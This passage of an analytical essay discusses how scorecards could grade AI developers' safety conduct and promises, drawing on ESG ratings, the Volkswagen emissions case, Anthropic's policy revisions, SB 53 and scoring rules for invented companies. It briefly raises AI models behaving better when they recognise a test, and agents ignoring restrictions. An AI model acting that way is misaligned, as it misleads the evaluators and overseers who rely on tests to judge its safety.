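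This is good evidence for giving past conduct some weight, but the effect was small. It also partly reflected polluters continuing to pollute, since the concerns included earlier emissions and violations. A grader might expect a developer that has published system cards late to do so again. The study gives much less reason to think that late system cards predict a weapons-related disaster. KLD's strengths were also not the same as promises, because some described things companies were already doing.

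Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal tested promises more directly in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies. They committed to serving customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that the companies that signed had broken environmental and labour laws more often than others in the same industries and had paid more in penalties.

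The comparison suggests that graders should give little or no credit for a signature alone. It does not show that signing made anyone behave worse, because companies with poor records may have had more reason to want good publicity. The Business Roundtable's statement was much vaguer than a good safety framework. It set no thresholds or deadlines, so the result is weak evidence about a company that promises to hold back a model at a specific test score.

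Ratings can also disagree because providers measure the same thing differently. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compares ratings from six providers, including MSCI, Sustainalytics and the business that LSEG later took over. The correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The paper sorts the providers' indicators into common categories and attributes 56% of the disagreement to differences in measurement, 38% to differences in what the providers chose to cover, and 6% to differences in the weights they gave each category.

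Graders of AI developers may therefore gain more from agreeing on how to measure incidents than from arguing about how much weight to give them. The Future of Life Institute's grades suggest something similar, since Meta's rank depended on how a grader defined conduct as well as on how much weight the grader gave it.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect," in which a provider with a good opinion of a company overall tended to score it well in individual categories too. The same could happen when one expert grades both a developer's framework and its incidents. Scorecard publishers could reduce this risk by assigning the two jobs to different people and hiding the framework grade from whoever assesses the incidents.

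### Volkswagen's high score

In September 2015, Volkswagen announced that it had come first among car makers in the review for the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices, which select companies for investors. It scored 91 out of 100, with full marks in areas including compliance and climate strategy. The review relied heavily on a questionnaire that companies filled in themselves.

On 18 September, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. The company had fitted about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised when a car was being tested and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The index provider removed Volkswagen the following month.

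A controversies score would have been little help before the announcement, because Volkswagen had kept the cheating secret and there was little bad news to count. The score would have dropped afterwards, but under LSEG's present rule a company with a main score of 91 could not fall below 45.5. An outside test exposed the problem. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from two Volkswagen models on real roads, and their 2014 report showed far more pollution than the official tests had.

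The Volkswagen case is relevant to grading AI developers because an AI model, like Volkswagen's cars, may behave better when it recognises a test. The developer might not know this is happening, and neither questionnaires nor counts of past incidents would reveal it. Outside testers have a better chance of detecting it if they can examine models under realistic conditions without having to tell the developer exactly what they will look for.

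### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

LSEG rates more than 16,000 listed companies, while the Future of Life Institute rates nine AI developers. A percentile ranking makes little sense for such a small group. If all nine developers had controversies and no two had the same record, each score would be about 11 points from the next. One more minor incident could move a developer down a place and lower its averaged score by more than five points, while a much worse incident might lower it by the same amount. A fixed severity scale like MSCI's would work with any number of companies.

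Graders also can't yet repeat Chatterji, Levine and Toffel's test for AI. Suppose five of the nine developers have bad safety records. If two developers chosen at random had serious accidents next year, there would be a 28% chance that both were among those five, so that result would be weak evidence that past records predict accidents. Graders would need many more companies or years of data, and the models would change a great deal over those years. Graders could learn sooner from smaller, more frequent events, such as agents ignoring restrictions, if developers reported them consistently.

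Controversy ratings are hardest to apply to AI developers because the worst AI harms may come without a milder public warning. Oil companies usually have many small spills for each large one, so a record of small spills gives investors some evidence about the risk of a large one. The first widely reported case of an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon could be a catastrophe. Until then, the developer might have a perfect 10 from MSCI. A developer with no safety framework would get the same score, since MSCI does not open a case merely because a company lacks a policy. For harms like these, graders have to use evidence that exists beforehand, including the developer's framework, outside attacks on its safeguards and reports of near misses.

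## Whether grading conduct penalizes companies that promise more

If graders give more weight to conduct, and judge it mainly by whether companies kept their promises, a company may get its best mark by promising very little, because it then has little to break. MSCI's perfect 10 for a developer with no safety framework is an example of this problem.

### Counting promises

Suppose that Calder, one of the invented companies from earlier, makes 20 safety promises and keeps 16. Its rival Marlow makes 2 and keeps both. A grader also has a list of 20 good practices, which happen to be the ones Calder promised, and neither company does anything on the list beyond the promises it kept. The leader depends on how the grader counts:

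| Rule | Calder | Marlow | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of promises kept | 80% | 100% | Marlow |
| Practices carried out, from a fixed list of 20 | 16 | 2 | Calder |
| Promises kept, minus 1 point for each one broken | 12 | 2 | Calder |
| Promises kept, minus 4 points for each one broken | 0 | 2 | Marlow |

If the penalty for a broken promise is *p* points, Calder scores 16 − 4*p* and Marlow scores 2, so Calder leads as long as *p* is below 3.5.

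These rules also affect what the companies promise next. If the grade is the share of promises kept, a new promise raises Calder's expected score only if Calder is more than 80% likely to keep it. Marlow can't gain from any new promise, because it already has 100%. Calder could also reach 100% by withdrawing the four promises it is going to break, as long as it does so before they fall due. If the companies are graded against a fixed list of practices, neither loses anything by attempting one more.

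A penalty for broken promises falls between these extremes. A new promise is worth making if the chance of keeping it is above *p* ÷ (1 + *p*), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty. A grader could therefore decide how sure a company should be before making a promise, and set the penalty to match. With a three-point penalty, Calder would still lead 4 to 2.

The Beta formula for a company's credibility starts every company with two kept and two broken promises. It gives Calder 18/24, or 0.75, and Marlow 4/6, or 0.67. Calder leads because two kept promises are very little evidence. But if Marlow had made and kept six easy promises instead of two, it would score 0.80 and overtake Calder, so the formula only corrects for very short records.

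### Which scorecards work like this

None of the scorecards described so far ranks companies purely by the share of their own promises they kept. SaferAI grades what companies write rather than what they do, but it also uses a fixed list, and a company that never mentions a subject gets 0% for it. The White House study also applied one list to every company it graded. However, that study and the checks on the Seoul pledge and the elections accord graded only companies that had signed, so a company could avoid a bad mark in all three by not signing.

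The Future of Life Institute's index loosely follows the rule with a penalty. Its reviewers gave Anthropic the best grade for its safety framework while criticising it for dropping its pause promise, but the institute does not publish how much this lowered the grade. DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no framework, got an F in that domain, so staying silent is clearly a bad strategy for this index.

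The objection that grading conduct penalizes companies that promise more is stronger against a list of violations. The Midas Project runs a dashboard called Watchtower, which, according to Gallagher, tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. This is useful evidence, but a reader who treated it as a ranking would favour companies with few policies to change or violate. California's SB 53 creates a similar incentive to promise less, because a large developer gets no reward for promising more than the law requires and risks a fine if it breaks the extra promise.

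### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic first published a detailed Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and could have used it to comply with SB 53. Instead, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, two weeks before the law took effect. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sabotage or loss of control by AI. The framework sorts models into tiers for these risks and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

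Anthropic said it would use the new framework to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the older policy would remain voluntary. The company reasonably wanted the voluntary policy to describe what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

Frequent revision may be another practical reason for having two documents, although Anthropic did not cite it. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025 and five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Under SB 53, a company must publish a justification for every material change to its legal framework. A company that expects to rewrite a policy every month or so might prefer to keep it in a document that the rule does not cover.

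Gallagher sees the split between Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy as a way to minimise legal commitments. She describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. She predicts that other companies will copy the approach.

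OpenAI also published its Frontier Governance Framework alongside a fuller policy, which fits her prediction. But two companies with similar lawyers, subject to the same law, might have reached this arrangement independently.

The best argument against the split is in Anthropic's own announcement, where the company praised SB 53 for ensuring that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, Anthropic dropped the pause promise in its voluntary policy. It did so openly, and SB 53 would have allowed the change even if the promise had been in the legally required framework, as long as Anthropic published its reasons. The split therefore did little to make the withdrawal possible. It matters more for promises still in force, because California's attorney general has a weaker basis for fining Anthropic if it breaks one that appears only in the voluntary policy.

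This shows that a leading developer will keep one document for what it thinks it should do and another for what it can be fined for not doing, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic wrote a thin document because it feared being held to a fuller one. A scorecard that deducted points only for breaches of the legal document would encourage companies to move more of their promises out of it.

### Pressure inside Anthropic

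*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of how a strict promise affected the company that made it. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy.

The promise worked well when the target was hard but achievable. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy. The work needed help from teams with other priorities, and a public goal made that help easier to get. When someone proposed weakening a filter, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. He thinks the potential embarrassment was a large part of why the promise was effective.

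The next level of safeguards had the opposite effect. People generally understood it to require protecting model weights from government-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would trigger this requirement within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to meet it in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar. Admitting that a model had crossed the line would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, which created the pressure he described to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities or that safeguards were on track. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) reports that Anthropic cited this perverse incentive as one reason for its new policy.

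This only partly supports the worry about grading. The pressure came mainly from the cost of a pause, and a bad grade would have added little to it. But the useful pressure came from embarrassment, which scorecards produce. Grading adherence may therefore help when a company can keep its promises and do harm when it can't.

Karnofsky was also frustrated that critics treated any loosening of the policy as dishonourable, and wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had shared that attitude. This matters for graders because it is testimony, from someone who shaped the original idea, that expected criticism can lead to smaller promises. But he has a clear interest in saying so, as an Anthropic employee defending a change he led.

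Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes reports estimating the risk from its models but does not promise to keep the estimate below a certain level. Karnofsky expected this to make honesty easier, because a bad finding would no longer trigger a drastic penalty. Anthropic's August 2026 report fits that prediction, since the company raised its risk rating and made the admission about the filters. However, more capable models could have led to the higher rating under either policy.

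### The federal investigation

Companies' safety statements may now also have consequences under federal law. On 30 September 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The agency had opened the investigation that summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). The day before the FTC's confirmation, technology leaders had signed an accord at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

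Two weeks later, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover marketing materials and documents about privacy policies as well as security incidents and safeguards, according to an unnamed source quoted by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. If the source is right, investigators will be able to compare what the companies told customers with the companies' own records.

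The FTC has not announced a case about broken safety promises and may never bring one. US law gives it two ways to do so, which the consultant Markus Brinsa describes in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026). A deception case requires a statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. An unfairness case requires a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

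A company that says less is less exposed to a deception case, though an omission can also be deceptive. Staying silent does not protect it from an unfairness case, which depends on the harm. Scorecards could likewise check whether companies' statements are true and also grade the harm companies do, regardless of what they have said about it.

The investigation is too recent to show whether companies will publish less because of it. A lawyer might well advise them to, because "we aim to isolate our test agents" is legally safer than "our test agents run in isolation", even if the second would be more useful to a grader.

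### Why people dislike hypocrites

Psychologists have studied whether people judge someone more harshly for breaking a standard they had publicly supported. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argues that hypocrites cause particular resentment because, by condemning others, they mislead people about their own behaviour and gain a good reputation they haven't earned.

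The researchers tested this in five studies. In the first, 619 people read four scenarios, including an athlete taking banned drugs and a student cheating on a take-home exam. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, the researchers varied who condemned the bad behaviour and whether participants knew how the person they were judging had behaved. Participants thought better of someone who condemned it, but only when they had no direct information about that person's conduct. In another study, condemning bad behaviour improved a person's reputation more than claiming not to do it.

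The researchers then compared people who all did the same wrong thing. Participants had a lower opinion of someone who condemned illegal music downloads while making them than of someone who lied about making them. They were much more forgiving of "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted sometimes doing it, and judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and said nothing. In the last study, admitting instead to an unrelated wrong of similar seriousness did not make participants more forgiving.

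If people judge companies in the same way, a developer that publishes a strict standard and secretly breaks it will attract more anger than one that never had a standard. The finding about honest hypocrites suggests that the developer might avoid the extra anger by admitting that specific breach. Publishing a report on biased chatbot answers, for example, would not make up for hiding a failure to protect model weights.

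The comparison with AI companies is loose. Participants read short stories about individuals who condemned other people, while a safety framework mostly describes what a company will do itself. The honest hypocrites also confessed before anyone caught them. A developer that admits a breach three years after making a promise has already had three years of good publicity from the promise. The experiments measured how people react, which does not settle how an expert grader should score a company, since a grader may want to correct for the public's reaction instead of adding to it.

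### Companies that stay quiet

Research on environmental claims offers more direct evidence about businesses. Some businesses say less about their environmental work than they could, a practice known as greenhushing. In *Greenhushing*, Font, Elgammal and Lamond (2017) checked the sustainability practices of 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District and found that the businesses mentioned only about 30% of them to customers.

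Businesses may keep quiet about their good practices for reasons other than fear of being called hypocrites. A guesthouse, for example, may leave its recycling scheme off its website because holidaymakers don't want to feel guilty. *Strategic Silence* (Carlos and Lewis, 2018) focuses on hypocrisy, examining whether American companies publicised their place in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index. It concludes that some didn't because they wanted to avoid accusations of hypocrisy.

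Both studies make it plausible that AI developers would keep quiet to avoid criticism. But the businesses were silent about things they had already done, so their silence deprived the public of information without directly harming the environment. An AI developer that decides not to promise a safeguard may also decide not to build it. According to Karnofsky, the public goal helped get the jailbreak defences built, so silence could do more harm in AI than it did in the Peak District. AI developers also have stronger reasons than a guesthouse to keep talking about safety, because they need to impress governments, large customers and potential recruits, who may ask about it.

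### What a broken promise costs other people

People who worry that grading conduct penalizes companies for promising more treat a broken promise as equivalent to a missing one, except that it unfairly embarrasses the company. Many critics reply that a broken promise does harm of its own, because other people acted on it.

Several people made this case in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account. Another said people had made career decisions because of the pause promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had relied on it.

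Campaigners may have relied on the promises too. A commenter estimated that about 60% of the AI safety community's talent and funding had gone into plans built on conditional commitments and the tests that would trigger them, rather than into campaigning for an immediate slowdown. This is only one person's impression, and others in the discussion thought he had overstated it. If he is even roughly right, the promises affected what people asked governments to do.

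The evidence is clearest for lawmakers. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on catastrophic risks, before the legislature took up SB 53 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Gallagher argues that the laws California and New York eventually passed gave legal weight to companies' voluntary frameworks but let the companies decide what the frameworks contain. Karnofsky agrees that much of the most promising regulation consists of requiring companies to have such a policy. A company that weakens its framework therefore also weakens its legal duties. Lawmakers who expected the frameworks to stay strong might have written stricter rules if they had known that companies would weaken them.

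It is harder to show that rivals relied on Anthropic's promise. Other developers adopted similar policies and later weakened them, but Anthropic's withdrawal can't have caused OpenAI to do so. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped the pause.

Anthropic can also say that people should have read the policy more carefully. METR's original 2023 proposal allowed escape clauses that let a company continue if less careful rivals were pressing ahead. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that continuing was no longer safe. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic's policy always allowed revisions and mentioned this possibility. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter replied that if the promise was conditional, Anthropic could have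 written it that way.

Breaking a promise should lower a company's grade somewhat more than never having made it, because the company benefited from the promise while others bore the risk. The penalty should be larger when the promise was firmly worded, when the company gave little notice before breaking it, and when there is evidence that people relied on it. A vague aspiration that nobody relied on deserves a small deduction or none.

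### Remedies

Zach Stein-Perlman argued on AI Lab Watch that a company that identifies a good safety measure should announce it, carry it out and show that it is doing so. This makes the company more likely to follow through, earns it credit, draws attention to the measure and encourages competitors to adopt it. A scorecard that makes silence the safest choice would lose these benefits, so a scoring rule that avoids this is worth looking for.

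The simplest fix is to score every company on the same fixed list of practices, whether or not it has promised them. Marlow would get 2 out of 20. It would also get credit for a practice it carried out without promising it, as long as it published evidence. But a list made in 2026 will miss some of the practices that matter in 2028, and companies may concentrate on what the list rewards. Karnofsky warns that when the people carrying out a safety measure consider it unreasonable, they may comply literally and neglect its purpose. Graders could revise the list every year and leave a few points for useful practices that aren't on it.

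**A floor score for having no policy** deals with complete silence. With a five-point penalty, Calder would score 16 − 20 = −4, below the 0 of a company with no promises and no practices. A grader could prevent this by giving any company without a policy a fixed score of, say, −10. Marlow could still avoid that score with its two easy promises, so the floor should apply to each important subject separately. The ten subjects in the state laws would be a good starting point. A company that wrote about only two of them would get the floor score for the other eight.

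The floor shouldn't protect companies that behave very badly. If a company published 20 firm promises and broke all of them, it would be odd to rank it above one that openly declined to make any. A grader could limit the floor to companies that keep at least half of their promises.

**Credit for disclosing a breach** would reduce the penalty for honesty, as it would for incidents that companies report themselves. With a four-point penalty for each broken promise, Calder loses 16 points for its four breaches and scores zero. If it disclosed all four promptly and the grader halved the penalty, it would lose 8 points and score 8, well ahead of Marlow. The experiments on honest hypocrites suggest that the public might accept this too. The credit should shrink the longer the company waits, and disappear if a journalist or regulator finds the breach first. Otherwise a company could make promises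 freely, enjoy the publicity and confess when it was about to be caught.

Legal risk discourages such admissions, as it discourages incident reports. Calder's admission could become evidence in a lawsuit or an FTC investigation, so its lawyers may oppose it despite the eight extra points on a scorecard.

**Separate marks for ambition and adherence** would lose the least information:

| Company | Ambition | Adherence |
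|---|---|---|
| Calder | 20 of 20 practices promised | 16 of 20 promises kept |
| Marlow | 2 of 20 practices promised | 2 of 2 promises kept |
| A company with no policy | 0 of 20 practices promised | No promises to check |

Readers could see that Calder promises much more and sometimes fails, while Marlow is reliable but promises very little. The company with no policy is left blank because it made no promises, so a score of 100% would be absurd and a score of 0% would wrongly imply that it had broken some. Showing the counts next to the percentages also keeps Marlow's record on two promises from looking as impressive as a long one.

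If a publisher needs one number, it could multiply the two marks. Calder would get 100% × 80% = 80%, and Marlow would get 10% × 100% = 10%. These match the fixed-list scores because both methods count kept promises out of 20. A broken promise therefore scores the same as one never made, and a grader who accepts that breaking a promise harms people who relied on it should subtract a further penalty. Averaging would be worse because it would give Marlow 55%, mostly for keeping two promises.

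Some statements should be graded as neither kept nor broken promises. Stein-Perlman recommends that companies explain their plans for various situations and distinguish these from binding commitments. Changing something that a company had labelled a plan from the start would not count as a breach, though a plan would earn less credit for ambition than a commitment. He also suggests conditional commitments for measures that would be costly and ineffective if only one company took them. The company would promise to act if all the other frontier developers did, and explain how those developers could assure it that they would. A pause promise in that form would have been weaker than the one people thought Anthropic had made, but Anthropic would have had less reason to withdraw it.

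Separate marks would also help with companies that keep two frameworks. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes both of the company's frameworks and links them to the Seoul commitments, so a grader has good reason to check adherence to the fuller policy as well as the one California can enforce. The ambition mark could also be based on the fuller policy, with a note on how many of its promises appear in the enforceable one.
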